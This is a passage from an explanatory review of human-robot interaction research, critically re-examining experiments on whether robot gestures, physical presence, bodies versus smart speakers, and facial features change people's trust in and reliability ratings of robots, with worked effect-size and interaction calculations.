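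Students trusted the five-fingered robot hand more than the real human hand (p = 0.04), although they found the human hand much more human-like than either robot hand. Merwin and colleagues then predicted trust from the kind of hand and four perceived qualities together. A one-point rise in liking went with a 0.48-point rise in trust, and a one-point rise in perceived intelligence with a 0.37-point rise. The coefficient for human-likeness was slightly negative (−0.16) but not distinguishable from zero.

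This counts against a simple version of the social view, but not decisively. Students completed all the ratings together after the videos, so the analysis cannot show that liking or perceived intelligence caused trust. Human-likeness might also affect trust through those two qualities, for example by making a hand seem cleverer, and holding them constant would hide that part of its effect. Perceived intelligence includes ratings of competence, and the trust scale has items about consistency and reliance, so it is not very surprising that the two are associated.

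Trust also showed no clear link to how far students' eyes followed the pointing. The estimate was 19 milliseconds less for each extra point of trust, but the 95% interval runs from about −105 to +68 milliseconds, so a meaningful link in either direction is still possible. humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes an experiment with young men in which trust did predict later behaviour, but only when the robot was expressive, not when it kept still.

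When a hand pointed at a box, the wand was just as likely to come out of the other one, so the pointing didn't help predict where the wand would appear. Students who looked where the hand pointed were treating the gesture as informative anyway. But there was no penalty for looking at the wrong box, and they might have stopped following the gesture if there had been one.

### Gestures that inform and gestures that decorate

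A gesture carries information if someone who couldn't see it would know less about what to do or expect. Otherwise it only decorates the speech. The same movement can do either. If a station robot says "it's over there", a traveller needs to see where it is pointing, but if it says "platform 4, on your left", the pointing adds little unless the hall is noisy.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, measured how much movement can convey without words. They showed 210 people short clips of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The clips showed Spot at a crossing, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten of the 78 clips and picked from six options what Spot would do next. In some clips Spot gave no signal. In others it used lights, a written message, a spoken message or body language, such as leaning into a turn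 or crouching to let someone pass. Some clips combined signals.

With no signal, people answered correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. Spot's body language raised this to 44%, compared with 58% for lights, 82% for speech and 88% for text. Adding a second signal that agreed with the text, speech or lights did not raise accuracy further.

Body language did not make people more confident in their predictions, even though they were right three times as often with it. Their confidence was about 4.7 out of 7 with no signal and 4.2 with body language. People were far too confident without a signal, and the movements brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Body language also did not raise trust in Spot to move safely around people. Trust was about 4.5 with no signal and a little above 5 with speech or text, but none of the differences between signals was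 significant. Cohen and colleagues used videos and had not optimised the movements, so better body language seen in person might have a larger effect.

The kitchen experiment fits this pattern. The robot's sentences already contained everything people needed, and matching gestures did not change the error rate. But mismatched gestures quadrupled it, so people were using the gestures even though they didn't need them. A designer can't add pointing to a robot's speech just as decoration, because people will act on it when it is wrong. Rhythmic hand movements that don't indicate anything are safer in this respect.

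Travellers have good reason to rate a robot as more reliable when its pointing helps them find their platform, but not when it only moves its hands in time with its speech.

Gestures can also convey information about the robot itself. Maehigashi and Yamada cite earlier work in which a robot's posture and speed of movement changed how confident people thought it was. A station robot could move hesitantly when it was unsure of a platform, so that travellers would know which answers to trust less and check against the departure board.

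## The same robot in the room and on a screen

Many participants in the experiments described so far saw the robot only on video, watching Otto plan a holiday, Sota bow or Spot turn corners. Videos are cheap and identical for everyone, but if sharing a room with a robot changes how reliable people think it is, the results may not hold for a robot at a real information desk.

To test whether a robot's physical presence matters, researchers have the same robot say the same words and make the same movements for every participant. Some participants sit opposite the robot, while others see it over a live video link. Other comparisons change more than the robot's presence. Some replace the physical robot with an animated copy, and others use a recording, which participants can only watch. Tsoi and colleagues separated these two changes by having participants meet a robot in a real or simulated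 setting and either take part themselves or watch a video.

Many researchers expected the robot in the room to do better. Their embodiment hypothesis is that a physical body makes people enjoy and engage with a robot more. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviews 65 studies of the subject. But the hypothesis doesn't cover reliability ratings, and few experiments have measured them.

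### A robot across the table

Cory Kidd, later a co-author of the Mel study, did measure them in a master's thesis, *Sociable Robots* (2003). The robot had a face, moving eyes and a jointed neck that let it lean across the table, and it spoke in a recorded woman's voice. Half of the 82 participants sat opposite the robot, and the others watched it live from the next room on a television turned on its side. Kidd matched the robot's apparent size and distance between the groups, and set the volume so that its noisy motors were equally loud for both.

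Half of the participants listened to the robot give a short lesson about Nunavut, a territory in Canada, and then answered its questions. The rest ranked 12 items, such as water, a mirror and a bottle of vodka, by how useful they would be in a desert. The robot then showed its own ranking and gave reasons for it, and participants could revise theirs. The robot's ranking was each participant's own, reshuffled in the same way every time. Its first choice was always the item the participant had ranked third, for example, and its second was the item ranked seventh. Everyone therefore started equally far from the robot's ranking, and anyone who moved towards it was following a ranking that wasn't based on expertise.

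The table shows how much the robot's presence changed people's ratings. The d values are calculated from Kidd's F values, using the same method as for Mel.

| Measure | Sample item | Higher rating for | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | "The robot has my best interests in mind." | robot in the room | 0.63 | 0.006 |
| Trust | "The robot was sincere." | robot in the room | 0.37 | 0.099 |
| Information quality (desert task only) | "How helpful were the robot's suggestions?" | robot in the room | 0.30 | 0.34 |
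| Credibility | "Honest" to "dishonest" | robot on television | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Reliability | "The robot seems reliable." | little difference | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Engagement | "How engaging was the interaction?" | little difference | 0.09 | 0.70 |

Only the difference in altruism was significant. The difference in trust was the next closest to significance, and the trust scale is also mostly about the robot's intentions, such as whether it was honest and willing to listen. Both scales measure something like what Ullman and Malle call moral trust. Being in the room seems to have made the robot look better-intentioned but not more dependable.

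Kidd's reliability ratings can be compared with Mel's because both used the same four items. Kidd's two groups differed by only about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, and the 95% interval excludes a d larger than about 0.5 in either direction. Mel's gestures lowered its rating by a d of about 1.2. The comparison is rough because the robots and tasks were different, but it suggests that how a robot moves can affect its reliability rating far more than whether it is in the room.

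Kidd's own list of findings and a later account both made the results sound stronger than they were. The text of the thesis gives p-values below 0.07 for trust and 0.10 for information quality, but the full tables give 0.099 and 0.342. In the list of findings, Kidd states that people trust a present robot more and that women find the robot more reliable than men do. The p-value for that gender difference was about 0.18, and Kidd had called it "definitely not significant" a few pages earlier. Two years later, Sidner and colleagues wrote that people in Kidd's study had found the present robot more altruistic, persuasive and trustworthy, and its information better.

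By then, Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, had regrouped the same 82 people's answers into eight new scales and reported no significant difference between the robot in the room and the one on television. They also described an experiment in which 32 people looked through a slot at a pair of robotic eyes, an animated copy of those eyes on a screen, and a person's eyes. People found the robotic eyes more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animated ones, though not significantly more reliable. From the two experiments together, Kidd and Breazeal concluded that it matters whether a robot really exists, not whether it is in the room.

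That conclusion was too strong, because the two experiments used different robots and tasks, and a non-significant difference in one of them doesn't show that presence has no effect. The analysis of the eyes also has more than 2,300 degrees of freedom for only 32 people, so it must have treated each person's many answers as independent, as the analysis of the Larry experiment did.

### Books in the bin

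Kidd also measured how far people revised their desert rankings to match the robot's. They revised them more when the robot was in the room, but the difference fell just short of significance. The effect on behaviour was clearer in an experiment published in 2011, in which people moved books at the request of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it readily in both cases. But when it asked them to put books in the bin, they were more likely to do so if it was in the room.

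People may comply less with a robot on a screen because a flat image makes it harder to tell where the robot is pointing. The researchers tested this by adding depth information to the video for some participants, but people still complied more with the robot in the room.

In the questionnaires, people also described a more positive interaction with the robot in the room than with the one on a screen. But obeying the request to throw the books away is weak evidence that people thought the robot reliable. Someone might obey because refusing feels ruder face to face, or because they assume the experimenter will retrieve the books. Someone else might think the robot is usually reliable but refuse because this request sounds like a mistake.

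People in the book experiment also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room, and the researchers took this as a sign of respect for its personal space. But Kidd found that people sat closer to the robot than to the television, which Kidd had predicted as a sign of interest. If both a shorter and a longer distance can be interpreted as a favourable response to a robot, distance alone is poor evidence of trust.

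In *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), Li surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots were more persuasive, made a better impression and led to better user performance when they were in the room. However, Li assessed the direction of the effects rather than calculating their average size, so a small, uncertain difference could count as much as a large one.

Later evidence on compliance was also weaker. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes an experiment in which people searched for targets on a screen and received ambiguous feedback. When they asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, and was either in the room or on live video. Some people obeyed a robot for up to 11 minutes, though people obeyed the human coach more. The coach's presence in the room had only a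 weak effect. Throwing away books is a stranger request than carrying on with a dull task, so presence may matter more when people have a reason to hesitate. No experiment has compared the two requests directly.

### No clear average difference in 34 studies

The strongest challenge to the embodiment hypothesis came in 2025 from *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of results from many experiments) by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues. They selected experiments that compared a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They sorted the outcomes into 16 groups and pooled the results for three of them: anthropomorphism, engagement and social presence, the feeling that an artificial agent is a real social being.

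The reported total of 34 studies is the sum of 12 for anthropomorphism, 12 for social presence and 10 for engagement, so some experiments may count more than once. The results in the table exclude five outliers. Here r is the correlation between the type of robot and the outcome, and I² is the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Average r | 95% interval | I² |
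|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

None of the three averages differs significantly from zero. But this does not mean that presence makes no difference, as the intervals show. With groups of equal size, a correlation can be converted into an effect size:

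d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

Ignoring the sign, an r of 0.41 corresponds to a d of about 0.9, so the data on social presence and engagement are compatible with either no average effect or a large one. The result for anthropomorphism is more informative because its interval excludes a d above about 0.4.

The high I² values mean that the experiments' results differ by more than chance would produce, so an average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. Presence doesn't always help. In one experiment, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, possibly because the real robot's novelty distracted them. Esterwood and colleagues compared screens with virtual reality, but this did not explain why results varied. They suggest that researchers should ask when presence matters rather than whether it does.

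The paper gives I² values of 79% for social presence and 75% for engagement. I² is calculated from Q, another measure of disagreement, and the Q values in the text (3.87 and 3.2) are far too small to produce those percentages. Q values of 38.7 and 32 would fit, so the decimal points are probably misplaced and the I² values are probably right.

The meta-analysis did not pool results for trust or reliability. Esterwood and colleagues chose their three outcomes partly because earlier work had linked them to trust, but that link can't replace a direct measurement, because one rating can change without another. In Kidd's study, being in the room raised the robot's perceived altruism but hardly changed its engagement score.

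*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a larger meta-analysis of how willing people are to accept a robot, comes closer. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants and divides acceptance into eight parts, including trust, enjoyment, anxiety and actual use. The overall correlation, from 25 of the studies, was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.16. A large average effect on acceptance is therefore unlikely, since even the upper limit corresponds to a d of only about 0.3. The effect on trust was not significant either. But the results again varied moderately or highly between studies, and trust can combine several beliefs, so reliability ratings could still have changed in some studies.

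### A museum guide and an industrial robot

Individual experiments with virtual reality have also found no clear difference in ratings, but some were too small to detect one. In *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023), 30 people toured a small art gallery with Temi, a wheeled, armless robot that told them about five paintings. One group followed the real robot, another met it through a virtual-reality headset, and a third steered through the gallery on a screen with a gamepad. Afterwards, participants estimated what percentage of the time the robot had shown various trustworthy qualities.

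The average scores were 83.9 for the real robot, 81.7 for the one on the screen and 78.8 for the one in virtual reality, with no significant difference (p = 0.51). Plomin and colleagues put the power of this test at 15.5%, meaning that an experiment of this size would detect true differences as large as those observed only about one time in six. With ten people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between the real robot and the one on the screen runs from about 7 points in favor of the screen to 12 points in favor of the real robot. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether presence affects trust.

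The distance people kept from the robot did differ. On the way to the first painting, they followed the real robot at an average of 0.74 metres, the virtual-reality version at 0.98 and the screen version at 1.98. Plomin and colleagues had chosen distance as a behavioural sign of trust, but difficulty with the gamepad is a simpler explanation. One participant felt unsure how to use it, and people who had never used one stayed further away than those who had. By the fifth painting, the groups showed no detectable difference, probably because people had learned to steer.

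A larger 2026 comparison used an industrial robot and its virtual twin. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In one study, 61 people played a collaborative game with a physical robot built to work alongside people, and in another, 39 people played the same game with the virtual twin. The researchers kept the robot's behaviour and the course of the game the same. None of the self-reports, including those about trust, differed significantly, but people took longer to complete the tasks with the physical robot.

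Groups of 61 and 39 give about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.57. If the true d were 0.3, the comparison would miss it about 70% of the time, and an experiment would need around 175 people per group for the same 80% chance. So the robot's body is very unlikely to have affected trust here as much as Mel's gestures affected judgments of reliability, but it could have had a small effect. The participants also came from two separate studies, so differences between the samples could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the robot's body.

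To show that presence makes no practical difference, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then find a confidence interval that stays within that limit in both directions. If the limit were a d of 0.3, for example, Kidd's reliability result would not qualify, because its interval extends to about 0.5.

### Does presence affect actions more than ratings?

Some of the evidence suggests that a robot's physical presence can change what people do even when it doesn't change how they rate the robot. In the industrial-robot comparison, the time people took differed but their ratings did not. In another experiment, people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after hearing health advice from a robot in the room than from the robot on video. Esterwood and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which a physical body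 improved objectively measured outcomes but not people's own ratings.

The newer meta-analyses do not confirm this pattern. For engagement, Esterwood and colleagues found an average r of −0.17 with objective measures, such as how long people looked at the robot, and −0.08 with questionnaires. Each average comes from only five studies, and the intervals overlap almost completely. In the meta-analysis of acceptance, the type of measure did not explain the differences between studies either. In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, people even accepted bad suggestions more often from the adviser without a body.

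These behaviours are also too varied to combine into one answer. Taking longer over a task might mean people are being careful around a heavy machine. Looking at a robot shows attention, and obeying an odd request may show only politeness. Choosing the snack that a robot recommended is closer to reliance. Revising a desert ranking is even closer to over-trust, because Kidd's robot had no expertise, but the effect of the robot's physical presence on those revisions was uncertain.

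If physical presence makes people follow a robot's directions without changing how reliable they think it is, questionnaires would not reveal the problem. A traveller might rate the robot at the desk and the robot on the screen as equally reliable, but go to the wrong platform only when the one at the desk sends them there. Video experiments would not reveal the problem either, even if they measured reliability ratings accurately. To detect it, researchers would need to have both versions sometimes give wrong directions, and record where people go as well as how often they think the robot is right.

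## Adding a robot body to a system that works without one

A smart speaker can give the same answers as a talking robot in the same voice, but unlike a robot on a screen, it has no face. Comparing the speaker with the talking robot therefore shows what a body adds to a system that doesn't need one. A railway company would want to know this before buying a robot for its information desk, since a speaker could announce the same platforms.

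### A simulated fire, with a robot head or a speaker

In *Seeing eye to eye*, Robb, Lopes and colleagues (2023) asked 31 people, nearly all students, to deal with a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform. Each person commanded two drones and two wheeled robots through a spoken assistant, which raised the alarm, reported what the robots found and asked which one to send next. They had a few minutes to put out the fire before an automatic evacuation.

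Everyone did this twice, for about four minutes each time, once with the assistant speaking through a Google Home smart speaker and once through Furhat, a robot head whose face is projected onto a mask from the inside. Half the participants started with each device. Both devices used the same synthetic male voice, and a hidden operator picked the replies from prepared lines, so no language model was involved.

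Furhat looked at the participant when it spoke and at the display when the other robots were moving. It briefly showed fear when the alarm went off, sadness when it couldn't carry out a request, frustration if time ran out, and happiness if the fire was put out in time.

After each session, participants filled in a 14-item trust scale that runs from 0 to 100. They rated what percentage of the time a robot is dependable, makes errors, gives appropriate information and so on, so the score is closer to a reliability rating than most trust scores are.

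| Measure | Robot head | Smart speaker | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scale (average, 0–100) | 83.55 | 83.02 | 0.716 |
| Satisfaction (average, 1–5) | 4.07 | 4.15 | 0.522 |
| Time spent looking at the assistant in the first phase (median) | 7.8% | 0.6% | below 0.001 |
| Time taken to answer when asked for a decision (median) | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | 0.008 |

The two trust scores differ by about half a point. Because all 31 people rated both devices, the estimate is fairly precise. The 95% interval, calculated from the published t value, runs from 2.4 points in favour of the speaker to 3.5 points in favour of the head, or a d of about −0.2 to 0.3. This range includes only small effects, whereas Kidd's reliability result could not rule out a d of 0.5.

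The order in which people used the devices could have hidden a larger effect. People who met the robot head first gave higher satisfaction ratings to both devices. If their trust also carried over to the speaker, the gap between the two trust scores would be too small. Comparing only the ratings from each person's first session would avoid this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### "Potentially" trusted more

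At the end, Robb and colleagues asked participants which assistant they would trust more in an emergency. Going by the published percentages, 17 people chose the head, 7 the speaker and 7 neither. They reported this result as significant (p = 0.040) and concluded in their abstract that the robot was "potentially" trusted more.

This result is weaker than it looks. The test compared the answers with an even three-way split, but there is no reason to expect a third of people to answer "neither" if the head made no difference. Comparing only the 17 people who chose one device with the 7 who chose the other makes more sense, and gives a p of about 0.06. The researchers also found no significant difference in which interaction people preferred or which assistant they thought was better for the task.

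Robb and colleagues suggested three reasons why the scale and the question gave different results. First, trust in an emergency may be narrower than the general trust the scale measures. But participants filled in the scale minutes after handling an emergency, so they probably had one in mind. Second, the full 40-item version of the scale might have detected a finer difference, though the short version already leaves little room for one. The third and most convincing suggestion is that rating and ranking are different tasks. Someone who would give both assistants 83 out of 100 can still use the face to choose between them.

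So the experiment does not support the abstract's claim if "trusted" means "rated reliable". It supports a weaker claim, that people who have used both devices may tend to favour the head when they have to compare them.

Participants commented on the face in different ways. Seven said they felt comfortable with the robot, while four felt uneasy, and one of these called it "eerie". Four found the face distracting. Five said it made them trust the assistant, including one who thought a sociable face was "in a primitive human point of view, reliable". Two trusted the assistant less because of how the face was made. Another participant preferred the speaker because "everyone trusts computers".

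These reactions could partly cancel out in the average. The t value implies that the difference between a person's two trust scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so some people may have trusted the head noticeably more and others noticeably less. But some of that variation is random differences in how a person answers a questionnaire twice.

Ten people also gave the assistants' performance as a reason for their choice. One found the robot more responsive, and another said the speaker was faster and understood instructions better. The researchers had not designed the two to perform differently. People may have noticed small accidental variations in the operator's timing, or they may have preferred one device and then looked for a practical reason.

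### More looking and slightly faster decisions

Participants looked at the head far more than at the speaker, as expected, since a speaker offers little to look at. Their pupils were also slightly wider with the head during the first phase, when they were finding out where the fire was (p = 0.039). Robb and colleagues took both results as signs of engagement. Wider pupils can indicate mental effort, but pupils also widen in dimmer light, so looking away from a bright display towards the robot might have widened them too.

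People responded about 0.6 seconds sooner when the head asked them for a decision. The paper's p of 0.008 appears to be one-sided, because its test statistic (Z = −2.402) corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.016. The researchers also compared turn length, time on task and several other measures, and found no significant differences. With so many comparisons, one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

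Faster decisions did not clearly lead to better ones. Of the 29 people with usable eye-tracking data, 20 put out the fire and reached the final phase with the head, compared with 17 with the speaker. Success depended largely on which robots people sent, since the drones were faster. The head may have prompted people to answer sooner without helping them choose.

### Two bodies and four voices

Haresamudram and colleagues also found that a robot body made no clear difference to trust. Their 800 participants watched videos of a travel assistant called Otto. The robot was less expressive than Furhat. It used lights in its eyes and mouth to show when it was speaking or listening, much as the speaker used a ring of lights on top.

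Otto's four voices were a real man's voice, a modern AI-generated voice, an older text-to-speech voice, and the man's voice edited to sound robotic. Of the 195 people who heard the edited voice and gave usable answers, 32 complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on the 590 people who heard the other three voices.

The table shows those results. The last column, calculated from the F values, gives the share of the variation in scores that each feature accounts for.

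| Feature and rating | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, human-likeness | 6.00 | 0.015 | 1% |
| Voice, human-likeness | 43.55 | below 0.001 | 13% |
| Body, human-trust | 0.04 | 0.852 | below 0.1% |
| Voice, human-trust | 1.22 | 0.296 | 0.4% |
| Body, technology-trust | 1.50 | 0.221 | 0.3% |
| Voice, technology-trust | 2.98 | 0.051 | 1% |

The body's effect on technology-trust corresponds to a d of about 0.1. With this many people, the 95% interval excludes an effect larger than about d = 0.3 in either direction. However, reliability is only one of the three parts of that score, and the paper reports no separate result for it, so a change in perceived reliability could have gone unnoticed.

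The robot did not seem more human than the speaker, perhaps because its appearance raised expectations that it didn't meet, so the voices are a better test of the social view than the bodies. People found the real and AI-generated voices much more human-like than the older synthetic one, yet human-trust barely changed. This result may be limited to cases like this one, where people had just heard the assistant plan a whole holiday without a mistake.

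The voice may have had a small effect on technology-trust, but the result fell just short of significance. It became significant when the researchers included the edited voice (p = 0.039), although no two voices differed clearly from each other. An unclear voice harms a speaking assistant's performance as well as its manner, so people may have been right to trust it less.

Haresamudram and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Robb and colleagues, who they say found a significant difference in trust between a robot and a speaker. But that difference appeared only when people were asked to choose between the two. On the rating scales, neither experiment found a significant difference in trust.

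### When the cooking instructor fails

Furhat and Otto both worked properly. A body could matter more once an assistant starts to fail, because people then have to work out what went wrong and whether to carry on.

In *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compared how people reacted to failures by a human-like robot and by a smart speaker. People responded to the robot's failures more by looking at it, and to the speaker's failures more by talking.

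A companion paper from the same year, *Embodiment Effects in Interactions with Failing Robots*, reports the ratings. According to a summary by the blogger mazuha-chi (2020), people preferred the human-like robot overall, but it was harder to understand in difficult situations. The summary doesn't mention reliability ratings, and it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence even about preference. mazuha-chi also wondered whether a smart speaker was enough of a comparison. A speaker has no face and doesn't move, so comparing it only with a robot head can't show which of these differences matters.

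A cooking experiment published in 2021 separated the effect of a robot's body from that of its movements by including a robot head that kept still. Thirty people made spring rolls from three recipes, each with a different instructor: a smart speaker, a motionless Furhat robot head, and a Furhat that looked at the cook and at the ingredients it mentioned. All three used equivalent synthetic voices, and a hidden operator chose what they said.

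People directed 47% of their gaze at the moving head during its instructions, compared with 33% for the still head and 31% for the speaker. They also asked the moving head more questions than the speaker (an average of 4.0 compared with 2.5) and took about 20 seconds longer to finish. The still head made little difference compared with the speaker, except that people said "okay" or something similar more often to either head than to the speaker. Most of the extra attention to Furhat therefore seems to come from its gaze rather than from its face alone.

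In a second experiment, 44 other people cooked with the speaker and the moving head, and both devices made planned mistakes. The devices restarted the conversation, stopped in the middle of an instruction, didn't respond to the cook for 20 seconds, repeated a step or asked for an ingredient that wasn't there. People looked at the head more than at the speaker, and they looked at both devices more when something went wrong.

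Failures also made people hesitate. They acknowledged fewer instructions (0.9 on average, against 1.4 when nothing went wrong) and moved less, which the researchers took as a sign of confusion. These measures are the closest the cooking experiments come to measuring reliance, since someone who doubts an instruction may pause before following it. Neither measure differed significantly between the head and the speaker, so people seem to have been about as hesitant to follow one as the other, although the head attracted more attention when it failed. The published results include no ratings of trust or reliability, so they can't show whether people blamed one device more than the other.

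### A driver that doesn't drive

Adding a body seemed to raise trust in an experiment where the body had no function. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022) seated a small humanoid robot called NAO, as if it were the driver, on an industrial truck that steered itself with or without the robot.

Participants walked towards the truck in a corridor two metres wide and passed it three times. The truck travelled at 0.6 metres per second, either straight ahead or curving to one side. Nineteen people met the truck with NAO on top, and fourteen met it without NAO. The robot turned its head to follow people once they came within about two metres.

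The average trust score was 59.7 with the mock driver and 52.5 without it, on a scale from 10 to 70. This difference (d of about 0.7) is larger than any effect of a body on trust in the comparisons with speakers, but it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.4. The increase is described as significant in the abstract but as marginal in the results section, where p = 0.051. Thirteen of the 19 people who met the driver were women, compared with five of the 14 who didn't, so the groups may also have differed in other ways that affect trust.

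The result is hard to interpret because a single answer about reliability makes up 40% of the score. The researchers adapted a questionnaire for factory robots that pick things up, and dropped four items because the truck had no gripper. To keep the original balance, they multiplied the one remaining reliability item by four and the one remaining item about the robot's motion by two, then added the items about working safely with the robot. The whole difference could come from a rise of 1.8 points in the reliability answer alone or from a rise of 0.7 points on every item, and the paper doesn't report the items separately.

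Other attempts to make industrial robots look more human have not raised trust. Schreiter and colleagues mention a robot arm that wore sunglasses and made breathing-like movements. People found it more sociable and likeable but didn't trust it more. A face on a screen attached to another robot arm didn't change trust either. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that those robots had harder tasks, such as handing over objects, so people were less ready to assume they would succeed.

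NAO may also have given people useful information by turning its head to follow them, which suggested, correctly, that the machine had detected them. But the truck kept to its route and speed whatever the head did, so the robot's gaze was no evidence that the truck would brake. A pedestrian who thinks the driver has seen them might step out, wrongly expecting the truck to stop. Schreiter and colleagues warn that raising trust through appearance alone could lead to over-trust, such as when a truck fails to brake for someone in its path.

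### Changing only the eyes

Barrow and Moore (2025) made a much smaller change in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*. Like Robb and colleagues, they used a Furhat head, and they altered only the projected eyes and eyebrows. They expected large eyes, round eyes and thin eyebrows to raise trust because research on human faces suggests that people trust adults with babyish features more.

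Thirty-two people sat in front of the robot and each rated eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. For each face, they also played a game in which they chose how many tokens to give the robot. The game multiplied the tokens, and the robot could then return some or keep them all. Participants never found out what it did, so that its response to one gift would not influence the next.

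Round eyes raised the average trust rating from about 3.7 to 4.3 out of 7, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.5. They also significantly affected the number of tokens people gave (p = 0.001). Eye size made no overall difference, perhaps because the large eyes looked unnatural. Some participants called them "alien in appearance". Thin eyebrows seemed to help slightly, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

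The trust rating is the average of five items, four of which concern deception, suspicion, integrity and trust in general. The fifth is "The robot is reliable." A statistical analysis showed that people answered all five in much the same way, as if expressing a single impression. This makes sense because the robot hadn't done anything they could judge. They could only guess at its reliability from its face, and would probably make the same guess about its honesty.

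### Why the results differ

The table compares the four experiments that measured trust. Its effect sizes and 95% intervals are calculated from the published results, and the calculation for the eyes treats every rating as independent.

| Experiment | Change | What the trust score mainly covers | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and colleagues | Expressive head instead of speaker | How often the assistant works properly | 0.04 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
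| Haresamudram and colleagues | Humanoid body instead of speaker | Functionality, helpfulness and reliability | 0.1, direction not reported |
| Schreiter and colleagues | Mock driver added to truck | Safety and reliability | 0.7 (0 to 1.4) |
| Barrow and Moore | Round eyes instead of narrow ones | Honesty, suspicion and general trust | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) |

The use of video doesn't explain the differences. The rating scales showed no clear effect of a body either when people talked to Furhat in person or when they only watched Otto on video.

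A more plausible explanation is that the stakes differed. Haresamudram and colleagues call holiday planning relatively low-stakes and warn that their results may not hold where more is at stake, as in banking. But Robb and colleagues' participants rated the two devices equally even in a simulated emergency. The truck was the only machine here that could have hurt anybody. In the second cooking experiment, half of the participants could win an extra cinema ticket if they were among the fastest. They hurried, but they looked at the instructors about as much as the others did. *Take One For the Team* describes an escape game in which a robot's mistake either did little harm or lost the game. The severity of the mistake made no difference to ratings of the robot's warmth or competence. None of these experiments varied both the stakes and the robot's body and then measured trust, so the explanation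 remains untested.

How people made their comparisons probably matters more. Barrow and Moore's participants saw eight faces in a row, and nothing else about the robot changed. They could hardly avoid comparing the faces, like the people Robb and colleagues asked to choose between two assistants. A traveller who meets only one robot at a station can't make that comparison, so the robot's face might matter less.

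People also had very different amounts of evidence about performance. Those who used Furhat or watched Otto saw the assistant do its job before rating it, and most of the items were about how well it did that job. Barrow and Moore's participants had to judge from a face alone. If people use appearance mainly to fill gaps in what they know, it should affect trust most at the start and less as they learn how well the machine works.

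Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, found a similar pattern in an online experiment. People solved 36 arithmetic problems after seeing the answers of a partner, introduced with a picture as an AI, a social robot or a person. Every partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. People trusted the AI more than the person before they started and during the first 12 problems. After the errors began, trust in the AI fell more sharply than trust in the person, and trust no longer differed significantly between the partners.

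Maehigashi and colleagues concluded that trust in the robot fell between trust in the other two, but it did not differ significantly from either. Their experiment therefore shows that people's first expectations of a partner can fade once they see its work, but not what a robot's body adds to those expectations.

If the same is true of the mock driver, its effect should shrink as people learn how the truck behaves. Schreiter and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because their participants passed the truck three times but rated it only once, at the end.

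## When movement and performance are varied separately

The truck with a mock driver did its job every time, so Schreiter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the driver would also have raised trust in a truck that kept going wrong. Testing that requires a factorial design, which covers every combination of the two factors, manner and performance. Gombolay and colleagues' experiment had two levels of each factor, which makes it a 2 × 2 design.

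### What an interaction means

Suppose travellers use a station robot for a week and then estimate how often it is right. Some robots are right 50% of the time and others 80%, and travellers estimate both rates correctly when the robots keep still. The table shows two ways gestures could change the estimates.

| Invented example | Robot right 50% of the time | Robot right 80% of the time | Gap between the estimates |
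|---|---|---|---|
| Still robot | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Gesturing robot, outcome A | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Gesturing robot, outcome B | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

In both outcomes, gestures raise the estimates by 10 points on average. This average is the main effect of gestures. In outcome A, they raise both estimates equally. In outcome B, they add 20 points for the poor robot and nothing for the good one, so their effect depends on how well the robot performs. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction (the word has nothing to do with people interacting with robots). Its size is a difference between two differences:

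interaction = (80 − 70) − (80 − 50) = −20 points

In outcome A, travellers over-trust both gesturing robots but can still tell which is better. In outcome B, they can barely tell which is better, and they over-trust the one that makes more mistakes. A researcher who tested only good robots would find a 10-point effect in outcome A and none in outcome B, and might wrongly conclude from outcome B that gestures were harmless.

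Varying movement and performance separately also makes trust ratings more useful, although they still can't be compared directly with a robot's accuracy. If researchers know that one robot performs better than another, they can check whether people rate it higher and whether gestures shrink the difference in ratings.

The disadvantage is that interactions are hard to detect. With N people in four equal groups, and a spread of σ within the groups, the standard errors are:

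main effect: 2σ ÷ √N

interaction: 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error for the interaction between movement and performance is twice that for a main effect, so researchers need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely. Few robot experiments are that big. Crossing the two factors also fails to separate them if the robot's movements are part of its task, as when it points while giving directions.

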